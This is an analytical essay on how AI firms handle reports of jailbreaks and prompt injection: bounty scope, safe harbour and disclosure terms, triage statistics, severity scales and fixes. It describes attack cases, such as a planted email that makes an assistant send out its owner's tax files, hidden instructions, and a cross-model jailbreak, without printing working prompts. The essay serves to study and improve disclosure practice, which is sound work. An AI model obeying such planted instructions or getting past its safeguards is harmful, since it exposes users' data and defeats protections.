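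The argument is weaker for jailbreaks because "expected" can mean either predicted or intended. A chatbot maker can predict that some users will get around its safeguards and still not want them to. Software firms also predict that their code will contain bugs, and they pay for reports of them. A firm that has trained its model to refuse a question cannot easily claim that the product is working properly when it answers.

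It is reasonable for firms to require demonstrated impact for a prompt injection, and a researcher can meet this requirement by showing that the planted text makes the system leak a private file. The requirement is impossible to meet for a jailbreak if "impact" refers only to access rights, because a jailbreak by itself does not breach any.

A fairer test is whether the jailbreak gives people something they could not easily get elsewhere. Google's older rules excluded harmful answers already available online, and OpenAI lists rude language and easily searchable information as examples of jailbreaks it will not reward. These exclusions remove many trivial reports, but they also imply that the remaining jailbreaks could matter. Microsoft investigates answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm if the information is not readily available to the public. But it gives these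 reports no severity rating, and its Copilot bounty requires at least a moderate one.

Proving that a dangerous answer was a serious flaw would still be difficult. Someone would have to show that the instructions in it worked, and no firm could responsibly ask the public to try them.

Only two vendors give the lack of a discrete fix as a reason for not paying in their policies, but it raises the hardest practical problem. Brown and Jaycox write that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. They also say duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug.

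Ten policies accept prompt injection even though it also lacks a complete fix, so the lack of one does not by itself explain the exclusion. Google has also paid for reports of abuse risks that it calls "inherent to product features". One example is an app that lets people check which of their contacts use it. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could build a large database of users. Google's remedy is to keep the feature and limit how much anyone can use it. A filter that catches some jailbreaks also gives partial protection.

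Duplicate reports are a better reason to exclude jailbreaks, because a firm could pay a thousand rewards and still have the same weakness. Microsoft limits this risk for AI flaws in general by excluding patterns it is already trying to fix broadly. At the end of 2024, Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, which would let it pay for the work without deciding who was first. Other firms pay for jailbreaks in time-limited campaigns. These arrangements suggest that firms exclude jailbreaks from open bounties mainly because they cannot control the cost, and only partly because they consider jailbreaks unimportant.

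### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023 (Pringle, 2023). The rules excluded all model safety issues on the ground that they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechTarget). OpenAI wanted people to report these issues through a separate form so its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

OpenAI still gave the same reasoning in its rules in July 2024. Jailbreaks, instructions for "bad things", malicious code and hallucinations were out of scope. OpenAI promised safe harbour to people who studied these problems within its rules, and said it might reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases". Otherwise, reports about the content of answers could earn money only if they showed an additional security impact that OpenAI could verify directly.

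OpenAI then began to pay for some jailbreaks in private campaigns, including campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The public safety bounty of March 2026 went further by accepting reports of abuse and safety risks that do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. By 2026, a researcher could argue that the reported behaviour caused harm, whereas in 2023 a report's subject was usually enough to exclude it.

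The new programme changes less than its name suggests. The old exception for verifiable security impact would arguably have covered an attack that hijacked an agent and stole a user's data. The clearer additions are harmful actions by an agent that breach nobody's access rights, though a researcher must show that the harm is plausible and material. Agents also give OpenAI a reason to accept more reports, because a model that can send email or buy things can do damage that one that can only converse cannot.

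OpenAI's public programme still excludes jailbreaks, and its exception for other flaws reflects the old reasoning. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher with a serious jailbreak could probably argue that it creates such a path, but would still need to suggest a specific fix.

### Existing rules or separate ones

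Piao and colleagues describe two views of AI flaws. On one view, a flaw matters because of the security property it breaks, and existing rules cover it. On the other, AI flaws differ enough from ordinary bugs to need their own rules.

Red Hat, a business software company that also supplies AI models, applies the security-based view strictly. Like the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, it counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it harms a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Red Hat classes unexpected behaviour that harms none of these and falls outside the model's documented purpose as a safety issue, not a vulnerability. One advantage of this definition is that it does not need revising whenever someone invents a new attack.

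The counts by flaw type support this view, since policies accept nearly all the flaws they describe by what an attacker breaks. Piao and colleagues also point out that 82% of vendors have no AI-specific policy, which they take as a sign that most vendors think existing rules are enough. This evidence is much weaker, because the 82% includes 96 vendors with no channel for reporting any flaw, many of which have probably never considered the question.

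The case for separate rules begins with the fact that several vendors send AI problems to a different address from other bugs, which suggests that different people deal with them. Piao and colleagues imagine, in what they call a provocative simplification, that software engineers receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists receive the AI ones. They ask how a data scientist could "patch" such a flaw, and give retraining the model as one example. Microsoft and Google, which process some of the largest numbers of reports, have written detailed rules for AI, so other firms may do the same as they gain experience.

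For security flaws, the two views are compatible. Microsoft judges AI attacks largely by their effect on data, but it also describes attacks that have no obvious equivalent in ordinary software. One is membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. Microsoft rates this as moderate if the data is confidential. A researcher who read only a general rule about confidentiality might not realise that such a finding counts.

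The disagreement is more serious for jailbreaks, because it is about whether a model's safeguards are themselves something to protect. Under its older rules, Google accepted reports of inputs that reliably made a model misclassify something in "a security control", if an attacker could exploit the mistake. A researcher who got malware past an AI scanner would plausibly have qualified. Getting a forbidden request past a chatbot's safeguards also defeats a control, but Google's rule on jailbreaks excluded such reports. A firm that regards safeguards as security controls could pay for jailbreaks without giving up the security-based view. Anthropic has come close to this by extending its bounty to its safeguards.

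Piao and colleagues are less optimistic. They read the statements by OpenAI and Google as admissions that the companies sell products they can never fully fix, at least not directly. They compare this to how the software industry ships products first and improves security in later versions, and suggest that customers will have to buy extra filters to make up for insecure models. The comparison also gives some support to paying for jailbreaks, since software makers run bounties even though they will never find every bug.

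### Common harms that few firms accept reports about

The strongest objection to current scope rules is that they leave out many of the harms that AI products are known to cause. Only 5% of vendors accept reports about content problems, though these made up 41% of the incidents in Piao and colleagues' data (26% discrimination and toxic output, 15% misinformation). Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give considerable attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer), which account for less than 10% of incidents.

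The mismatch is clearest at OpenAI. The company accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions in the incident data and 26% of those concerning misinformation, yet the rules that Piao and colleagues examined put such problems "strictly out of scope". OpenAI's large share partly reflects how many people use ChatGPT and how closely journalists follow the company.

Piao and colleagues recommend that firms at least track these harms through dedicated reporting channels and by monitoring how people use their products. They do not conclude that firms should pay for reports of the harms. They consider OpenAI's published reports on malicious use a step in the right direction, but want firms to share enough data for outside researchers to study the harms.

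This is a sensible answer for most content problems. Bounties help firms find flaws they do not know about, but chatbot makers already know their products make false and offensive statements. They need to know how often this happens, to whom, and whether it is getting worse. Individual reports from people hoping for a reward would be a poor way to find out.

Some content problems, such as bias, can be hard for a user to notice in a single answer, but a researcher can reveal a pattern by sending hundreds of matched queries. Skyscanner gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias, so at least one firm thinks outsiders can do this work. Tracking also leaves the firm to control the data and decide what to fix. If it doesn't publish the results, outsiders can't tell whether their reports made any difference.

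## Terms for reporters: who may take part, legal protection and publication

A researcher who tests an AI system without the vendor's permission can lose her account or be threatened with legal action, even if she finds the kind of flaw the vendor wants reported. A safe-harbour clause gives at least partial permission, but few AI vendors publish one. Percentages from Piao and colleagues imply that about 54 of the 264 vendors they studied, or one in five, do so.

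### What a researcher risks without permission

The quickest penalty is account suspension. AI developers generally forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards and use automated checks to find people who try. A tester who asks a chatbot how to make a poison, to see whether it refuses, types the same words as someone who wants the poison. If the developer suspends her account, she can no longer reproduce the flaw for her report.

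Firms have also suspended people whose findings embarrassed them. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney suspended his account, then suspended a new one he opened, according to a 2024 IEEE Spectrum article by Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

Reporters may face legal action. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and both prosecutors and private firms can bring cases under it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. A firm can also sue for breach of its terms of service without relying on either act.

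In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, which reduced the risk of prosecution for conventional security researchers. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and it covers only work on security flaws. Someone testing whether an assistant will leak tax files is therefore better protected than someone testing whether a chatbot will give a forbidden answer.

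A request for a copyright exemption for research on bias and harmful output in generative AI failed in 2024. The US Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from firms' control over access to their platforms, which an exemption would not change. People who test model behaviour therefore depend heavily on what the firms promise.

Vendors' policies seldom help a researcher work out which laws apply. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of policies that do not mention AI require legal compliance, and three quarters of those name no particular law, telling researchers only to obey all applicable laws. Among policies that mention AI, 46% require legal compliance, and a few cite the EU's AI Act.

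### What a safe harbour covers

HackerOne offers its clients standard wording for a safe harbour. A firm that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith security research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to waive any terms of service that conflict with this. If someone else sues the researcher, the firm will make it known that she acted in good faith.

The promise binds only the firm that makes it. Suppose a researcher tests the email attack described earlier, in which a planted message makes an assistant send out its owner's tax files. A normal safe harbour would protect her if she used two accounts of her own and invented files. It probably would not if she sent the message to a stranger and received real tax returns, because firms usually require testers to keep away from other people's data. The stranger could also sue her, whatever the firm had promised. If one company sells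 the assistant and another runs the mailbox, she has a promise from only one of them.

A firm also cannot prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges, but unauthorised access is hard to prove when the computer's owner says it authorised the access.

Many safe harbour clauses protect "security research", but a firm that does not regard jailbreaks as security flaws could argue that its clause does not cover them. OpenAI's 2024 rules addressed this by extending safe harbour to jailbreak research. Other firms could do the same at little cost, since legal protection does not oblige them to pay for reports.

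A broad prohibition elsewhere in a policy can remove much of the legal protection it offers, because testers who break the rules lose their safe harbour. Piao and colleagues quote a rule against "Any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious lawyer might read as a ban on most adversarial testing.

A promise not to sue also doesn't stop an automated filter from closing an account. Anthropic gives people it accepts into its model safety bounty free access to a separate version of its latest model. This version has the same safeguards, and they may use it only for authorised testing. Keeping it separate presumably helps Anthropic's staff tell testers from attackers.

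### Policies that mention AI and policies that do not

Piao and colleagues compared the 48 policies that mention AI with the other 120. The last column below is a rough adjustment to their figures that leaves out the 21 vendors publishing only a contact address, on the assumption that none of these mentions AI or sets any of the terms listed.

| Term in the policy | Policies that mention AI | Other policies | Other policies, without bare contacts |
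|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | 67% | 18% | 22% |
| Commitment on response times | 65% | 31% | 38% |
| Restrictions on who may take part | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Guidelines on disclosure | 56% | 50% | 61% |

After the adjustment, the large gap in safe harbours remains, as does most of the gap in response commitments. The difference in restrictions on participants nearly disappears, and the order reverses for guidelines on disclosure. A bare email address is unlikely to come with rules about publication, so including such contacts makes the other policies look worse than they are.

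The gap in safe harbours does not show that writing about AI leads a firm to protect researchers, because firms with fuller policies are also more likely to mention AI, as Piao and colleagues point out. They divided policies into 15 elements and found that 42% of model providers had more than ten, while nearly 40% of all the companies had fewer than six. A company with a security team and a lawyer will probably write both a safe harbour and a paragraph on prompt injection. Adding "prompt injection" to a short list of accepted bugs does not by itself give researchers new protection.

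Some firms commit to responding within a fixed period, such as 90 days, while others promise only to reply as soon as possible. CISA's suggestion to acknowledge reports within two or three business days is much stricter than either. Researchers who work on ordinary software have long complained of late replies and too little feedback. Boucher and colleagues, cited by Piao and colleagues, had a similar experience with AI. They told several companies that hidden characters in a text could mislead the companies' commercial language systems, but they received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

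Restrictions on participants usually concern nationality or residence. Export controls and sanctions can prevent a firm from paying people in certain countries, and some policies bar those people from taking part at all. A ban on taking part is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a flaw is just as dangerous when someone in a sanctioned country finds it.

Firms have begun to restrict methods as well as people. Two of the nine vendors that most actively encourage reports of AI vulnerabilities have rules on researchers' own use of AI, including a requirement to disclose when they used it to write a report. Three of the nine also ask researchers to suggest fixes for the flaws they report. A fix for a conventional bug may take a paragraph to describe, but someone who has only typed questions into a chatbot is unlikely to know how to retrain it.

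### Google, xAI and Anthropic

The three companies set very different terms. Google accepts reports from anyone, although sanctions law limits whom it can pay, and it lets researchers decide whether to publish. In its general bounty rules, Google asks researchers to give reasonable notice before publishing, and those who don't will usually forfeit the reward.

Google gets reports from people it would never have thought to invite. The researcher gets a public record of the work, and other firms can learn from it. Google also has a reason to act on reports, because researchers are free to publish and it cannot keep an awkward flaw secret indefinitely. However, Google must read many poor reports and accept some risk that a researcher will publish too early.

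This arrangement works best when a vulnerability will be fixed by a definite date. The researcher who found the phone-number leak could safely publish once Google had retired the old form. A jailbreak with no complete fix may never become safe to publish. Google avoids the hardest cases partly by refusing to pay for jailbreaks, so its open rules have not had to deal with them.

xAI requires researchers to keep a report confidential until it is closed. This protects users while engineers work on the flaw and still allows publication in the end. But xAI decides when to close a report, and a researcher whose report stays open for a year must stay silent for a year. Rejection normally closes a report too. On a plain reading of the rule, then, a researcher could publish a rejected finding at once, even if xAI was wrong to reject it. Since the company pays only for conventional security flaws,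 most reports should at least have a recognisable end.

Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks is the most restrictive of the three. Once accepted and bound by the non-disclosure agreement, participants receive the harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer, and they can submit at any time. They may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the safeguards or models, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak they have found, even after Anthropic has resolved it.

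The agreement favors Anthropic, which may store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. Participants might be unable to discuss their own jailbreaks even after Anthropic describes them in its research.

Some of this secrecy is clearly for safety, because the questions concern biological threats and a working method of getting them answered could help someone cause mass harm. Participants gain a clear legal position, free access to the model and a chance of payment for something that Google will not reward. Anthropic gains a small group whose work it can follow closely, but it misses good ideas from people who will not sign the agreement or whose applications it rejects. The public loses more, because it learns the results of such campaigns only when the company chooses to publish them.

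The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is harder to assess. A jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on a competitor's model, so publishing it could put the competitor's users at risk. But the same agreement also forbids participants from warning the competitor privately without Anthropic's consent. Allowing private warnings to other affected developers after a fixed period would keep dangerous methods off the internet and still let those developers protect their users.

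### Unpaid back channels

Piao and colleagues use "back channel" for the email addresses and forms through which eight of the vendors accept AI reports without paying for them. With a back channel, the firm doesn't have to price each report or decide who reported a problem first. This suits somebody who stumbles on a strange answer and wants to pass it on, but it suits a professional less well, who would earn nothing for a week of testing.

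Anthropic has a form of this kind, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, alongside its paid programmes. Anyone can use it to report a universal jailbreak that draws out information about biological threats. The form covers almost the same subject as the confidential bounty but does not mention a reward. A person who finds such a jailbreak by accident can report it straight away through the form, or apply to the bounty and hope to be paid.

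The form is also narrow. A user who gets Claude to answer a single question about explosives has found a jailbreak that is neither universal nor about biology, and would do better to report it to the separate email address Anthropic gives for jailbreaks and harmful content.

Researchers who report jailbreaks outside such channels have had mixed results. Two academics, Michael Fire and Lior Rokach, found a universal jailbreak that worked on several leading models and warned the developers. Futurism reports that some never replied and others said the jailbreak was outside the scope of their bounties. It is reasonable not to pay for an out-of-scope report, but that reply is an inadequate response to a safety warning unless the firm also tells the researcher where to send the details.

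### A complaint about unanswered reports

In December 2026 a researcher accused Anthropic of failing to fix a jailbreak it had marked "resolved". According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, the researcher had reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and the company had marked both "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, the researcher tried one of them again with the same prompts, and it still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer the reports about it.

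The coordination centre CERT/CC had already published a note on the jailbreak, called Inception, in April 2025. The Greek article links to an IEEE Spectrum essay, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), which describes methods that got past the safeguards of nearly all the major language models. David Kuszmar is therefore probably the researcher behind the complaint.

However, that essay cannot be the source for the new claims, because it appeared in July, four months before the second test. iGuRu.gr's account is second-hand, and neither the researcher's own statement about the test nor any reply from Anthropic is easy to find, so for now the complaint is an allegation from one side.

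Even if the facts are right, they have several possible explanations. Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak on the models it offered at the time and reintroduced the weakness in a later one. Staff may have closed the report without a lasting fix, or the new messages may have gone to an address that nobody was reading. With a short reply, Anthropic could have told the researcher what had happened. Commitments to respond are useful for this reason, and they matter more for models than for ordinary software because outsiders cannot inspect a patch to a model.

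### Whom to tell when several firms are involved

CERT/CC's note listed eight services on which the same wording worked: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. A researcher who approached each company alone would have had to deal with separate rules at each one, and some had no public programme. Any company that demanded secrecy could also have made it harder to warn the rest. A coordinator can take one report, find the right contacts and publish one notice, but it cannot make a company reply and does not pay researchers.

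Reporting is also difficult when a product runs on another company's model. Someone who finds a flaw in a shop's chatbot may see only the shop's name. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the shop cannot fix it, and the developer may never hear of it unless the shop passes the report on. Microsoft refers such flaws to OpenAI, but a small shop may not know where to send them. The researcher's legal position is also split, because the shop's permission does not count as the developer's.

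Shared standards add a further complication because many companies use them and no single seller controls them. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI assistants to other software, so that the assistants can read files or manage business operations. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Companies write their own "servers", the programs that let an assistant reach a particular service.

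Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol. One, in a server made by Amazon Web Services, let the researchers bypass some authentication checks and carry out unauthorised operations in a test cloud account. Three others, in a tool that helps assistants work with code repositories, could have exposed confidential source code and login details. Another, in the open-source platform Ruflo, could have opened private networks to an attacker under some configurations.

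Alt Security had to deal with the makers of each product, because Anthropic, the company the headline points to, was mostly the wrong one to tell. Alt Security co-founder Noa Hen said the flaws came mainly from the way developers had implemented the protocol. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic no longer ran the standard and had not written the faulty code. The foundation could improve its guidance, but it could not patch Amazon's server.

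Amazon showed that this can work. It confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on 27 October, told users to upgrade and thanked Yuval Elbar, the researcher who had reported it. In all, the makers had released fixes for five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed in late November.

The figures cannot show that publicity gets flaws fixed where private reports fail. Researchers often hold back publication until a fix is ready, so public flaws will tend to be fixed ones whatever the cause. Alt Security also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem. Hen's explanation is that businesses receive more warnings than they can deal with. AI has made this worse by making flaws faster to find. After an initial period of human research, the team used an AI tool to speed up the search, which Elbar said then took three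 days. Working out who is responsible for each of several dozen flaws, and waiting for them to act, takes much longer.

### Proposals for reform

Three papers propose remedies, each for a different failure. The 2024 proposal by Cattell and colleagues mainly concerns reports that firms can dismiss because the reported problem involves no breach of access rights. Under their system of coordinated flaw disclosure, a developer publishes a fuller version of a model card, the document that describes a model's purpose and limits. A reporter then tries to show that the model does not behave as the card describes. If a report reveals a problem that the card does not cover, the developer can widen the scope to include it. An independent panel settles disputes, and automated tests help verify the evidence.

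The proposal gives people who report biased or false answers something definite to prove. It also gives developers a reason to write vague cards, because a model can hardly fall short of a card that promises very little. The panel is meant to keep developers honest, so it must be independent.

A trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tested part of the idea. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger, Judd and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants won cash for showing that the model's documentation needed to change. The judging panel came from the institute's own safety programme, so the trial did not test independent judgement.

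In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) ask developers to commit to protecting good-faith safety research from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) and from account suspension (a technical safe harbour). For the technical safe harbour, they suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that firms could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. An accompanying open letter drew hundreds of signatures.

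Longpre and colleagues object to programmes in which a company picks its own testers, because the company can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. That criticism applies to any bounty with an application process, including Anthropic's. The broad safe harbour they propose would protect only people who had obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, so a firm could still act against anyone who had not, including criminals who tried to use it as an excuse. This condition works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine a person's conduct afterwards, while a firm that sees dangerous questions arriving must decide quickly whether to cut off the account.

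*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), recommends a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, and a central body to pass reports to every developer a flaw may affect. The central body would have helped most with Inception. It would also need careful security, since a database of unfixed jailbreaks that work on many models would be an attractive target for thieves.

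Firms have adopted the legal parts of these proposals faster than the shared infrastructure. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which clients can add to their policies. It covers only systems that the adopting firm controls, so it does not solve the problem of supplier chains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which bans retaliation against evaluators. OpenAI's public safety bounty partly adopts the broader scope that the 2025 paper recommends.

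Anthropic has proposed common terms that developers and governments could use with each other to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has invited criticism of the draft. Shared terms would make it easier to pass a report from one company to another. But no central body routinely passes on reports of AI flaws yet, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on eight services still has to find a willing coordinator or write to eight companies.

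## How reports are checked and what counts as a fix

Once a report reaches the right firm, a triager has to repeat the attack, confirm that it does harm, check whether someone else has already reported it, and decide how serious it is. Each step is harder when the system may respond differently to the same input. In the email case from the background section, a stranger's message made an assistant send out its owner's tax files, but the same message might work on one attempt and fail on the next three.

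### Repeating the attack

The triager begins by recreating the researcher's conditions. For a language model, this means the same version, hidden instructions and permissions, and as much of the earlier conversation as possible. HackerOne advises its clients to give researchers a test copy of the system, filled with invented data that staff can reset, and to freeze non-critical updates during testing. While a freeze is practical for a campaign of a few weeks, it is hardly practical for a permanent programme covering a product that changes every month.

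The triager then runs the attack several times. OpenAI's public safety bounty requires text that hijacks someone's agent to work at least 50% of the time. The announcement does not say how many attempts the researcher must make, and a small number of attempts gives a poor estimate of the true success rate.

Suppose an attack works five times in ten. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small sample, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

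(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.5), n is the number of attempts (10), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The attack's true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 24% to 76%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

Many results near the threshold therefore depend on chance. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail 38% of ten-attempt tests, and one with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of them.

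### Is 50% too high?

An attack that works less than half the time fails OpenAI's test, but it can still be useful to an attacker. If it works 5% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Someone who sent the tax-file message to 100 people would expect about five sets of files. The attempts may not be independent, since a mail provider could notice the pattern after ten messages and block the rest, but the attack would still be well worth trying.

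*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 50% threshold is far too high. It recommends a much lower one, or accepting any flaw that someone has reproduced even once, because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. That example doesn't apply to OpenAI's bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. The essay also applies the 50% rule to every report, while OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacked agents. But the essay's main argument holds for hijacking too, because an attacker can keep trying and the theft of a file can't be undone.

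The main argument for a high threshold is the time triage takes. If an attack works half the time, a triager has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in five attempts. If it works 5% of the time, the triager needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance. At five minutes per agent run, that is nearly five hours on one report, which may be wrong. A triager who stopped after ten attempts would see no success 60% of the time and might reject a genuine flaw.

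Firms also worry that a reported attack may be a fluke. An agent may occasionally send the wrong file with no attacker involved, so a researcher who tries 200 messages and reports the one that worked may have found only a chance error. Running the same task without the planted text would help to distinguish an attack from such an error. A Meta policy quoted by Piao and colleagues excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

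OpenAI's detailed rules seem to allow some exploits that fall below the 50% threshold. The forum essay quotes them as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result is not a "one-off fluke". It is unclear whether an attack that exposes a whole mailbox but works only a fifth of the time would qualify under this exception or be rejected under the 50% rule.

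A firm could spend less time checking reports, without requiring a high success rate, by asking the researcher to run the repeated tests. A log of 100 runs, with a script to replay them, would let the triager check a sample. The success rate could then affect how serious the flaw is rated instead of deciding whether the firm considers it. Microsoft does something similar for attacks that infer secret information from a model's answers. It sets no fixed rate, but asks how much confidence or accuracy an attacker could achieve and disregards attacks that fall below a sufficient level.

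### Confirming the harm

A model's account of what it did is poor evidence, since it may have invented the secret it appears to reveal. In the email case, a researcher could put a made-up reference number in a fake tax file and check whether it arrives in the attacker's inbox. OpenAI requires researchers to use only their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

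GitHub asks for a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and considers a report incomplete if it says "this could lead to…" without demonstrating the result. It also asks who chose to trust the attacker's material. If a developer asks an AI tool to analyse a stranger's code, and instructions hidden in that code take over the tool, GitHub generally considers that the user's responsibility. The tax-file attack would probably pass this test, because the owner did not seek out the stranger's message.

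GitHub's rule makes sense for running unknown programs, which everyone should know is risky. It is harder to defend for an assistant, because people often use one to look at material they haven't read and so can't yet judge. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, instead lowers an attack's severity by one level if it needs some action from the victim, but still classifies it as a vulnerability.

### Many prompts, one weakness

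In its rules for open-source software, Google typically pays once per root cause and groups similar flaws together. This works when ten researchers report different ways to reach the same faulty function, because an engineer can point to that function. With a language model, the root cause could be as narrow as one phrase or as broad as the way the model learned to follow instructions. The narrow definition would make every new wording a separate flaw, while the broad one would mean paying only the first researcher.

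For safety problems, HackerOne defines an outcome in advance and attaches a fixed payment to it. It calls this outcome a flag, a term from hacking contests. Its example is a prompt that makes an image generator produce a picture containing blood. The person reviewing the report only has to check whether the picture contains blood and doesn't need to explain why the model produced it.

The rule is less helpful when several people reach the same flag. One researcher might ask for a kitchen accident, another might write the request in Welsh, and a third might work up to it over twenty messages. HackerOne's guide does not specify whether all three would be paid. If all three are paid, the firm could have to keep paying for rewordings. If only the first is paid, the third researcher has no reason to report a method that may be much harder to block.

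One way to decide whether reports are duplicates is to block the first reported method and then rerun the others. Any that still work are not duplicates under HackerOne's general rule, which groups reports that a single fix would resolve. However, the later researchers would have to wait for the fix to learn whether they had found anything new, and the answer would still be unclear if the fix only made their methods less reliable.

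Google has long distinguished individual cases of abuse from the weaknesses that allow them. Google (2020) said that reports to its abuse programme qualified if they would lead to changes in product code, rather than the removal of individual pieces of abusive content. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* also excludes one-off instances.

### Rating severity

Conventional scoring works well for some AI flaws but not others. CVSS, the scale GitLab uses, combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems. It suits the theft of tax files, but a chatbot that explains how to make a poison would score close to zero because it exposes nobody's data. CVSS also has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The bounty platform Intigriti argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings, but that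 AI safety needs scoring specific to each customer. A bank and a maker of children's games, for example, would reasonably disagree about how serious it is for a chatbot to swear.

Microsoft adapted the ratings from its ordinary security advisories for use with AI vulnerabilities. It bases the adapted ratings mainly on whom the attack affects and how confidential the data is.

| Attack | Highest rating | Lower ratings |
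|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, or inputs altered to cause a wrong answer | Critical if it takes another user's data or acts on their behalf with no action from them | Important if the victim must do something, such as click |
| Tampering with a model or its training data | Critical if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them content | Low if only the attacker is affected |
| Copying a model | Critical if the model is confidential | Important or low for less sensitive models |
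| Reconstructing training records | Important if the data is confidential | Moderate or low for less sensitive data |
| Extracting hidden instructions | Out of scope | None |

A triager can apply most of this table by answering a few factual questions. The table does not distinguish an attack that works nine times in ten from one that works once in twenty. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, but does not say how much weight it gives this.

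Google gives likelihood a more definite role. In the 2025 version of its abuse rules, which then covered AI products, Google rated both impact and probability as high, medium or low and set the reward from the combination. A report with high impact and low probability earned $1,337, the same as one rated medium for both. The first award for the phone-number leak described in the background section was also $1,337, and the later total of $5,000 is the top of the range for high impact and medium probability. Under this kind of grid, an attack that works 5% of the time might be rated low probability if each attempt needs a carefully prepared message to one person, or high if the attacker can email a million people.

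Google measures impact by the number of users at risk and the sensitivity of their data. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, the panel starts from the most dangerous attack it can think of, so a researcher does not lose money for underestimating a flaw. This approach is harder to apply to an AI agent with broad permissions, because the panel could imagine a disastrous outcome for almost any successful hijacking.

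Firms also disagree about particular flaws. Microsoft excludes leaks of hidden instructions, while HackerOne's sample table lists them as high severity in one row and as low severity in another if they contain nothing sensitive. A researcher could therefore report the same leak to three firms and get three different ratings, all consistent with published guidance.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026, a disagreement about a jailbreak led the US government to intervene. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and other companies had bypassed the model's safeguards and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic neither fixed the weakness immediately nor took the model offline, so the Commerce Department barred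 all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic then cut off all public access.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back about three weeks after its release, it argued that a shared severity standard would help developers triage new jailbreaks. Its draft, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, scores a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability (Quartz (2026)). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled the draft on CVSS. The company also said it would open a programme on HackerOne where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 for review.

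The draft improves on CVSS mainly by rating a jailbreak on what it lets people do, which is the right measure when no one's account has been breached. This will take longer to assess, because a triager can see at once that a file has reached the wrong inbox but may need a specialist to judge whether a model's answer gives an attacker real help. A jailbreak's discoverability can also change overnight if someone posts the method online, so a firm may have to rate the same jailbreak more than once.

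### What a fix can be

The maker of the email assistant could try several kinds of fix, and each would leave some version of the attack open.

Engineers could change the code around the model, for example to strip invisible text from messages before the assistant reads them. That would block instructions hidden in white letters on a white background, but an attacker could still write them in plain view or put them in an attachment.

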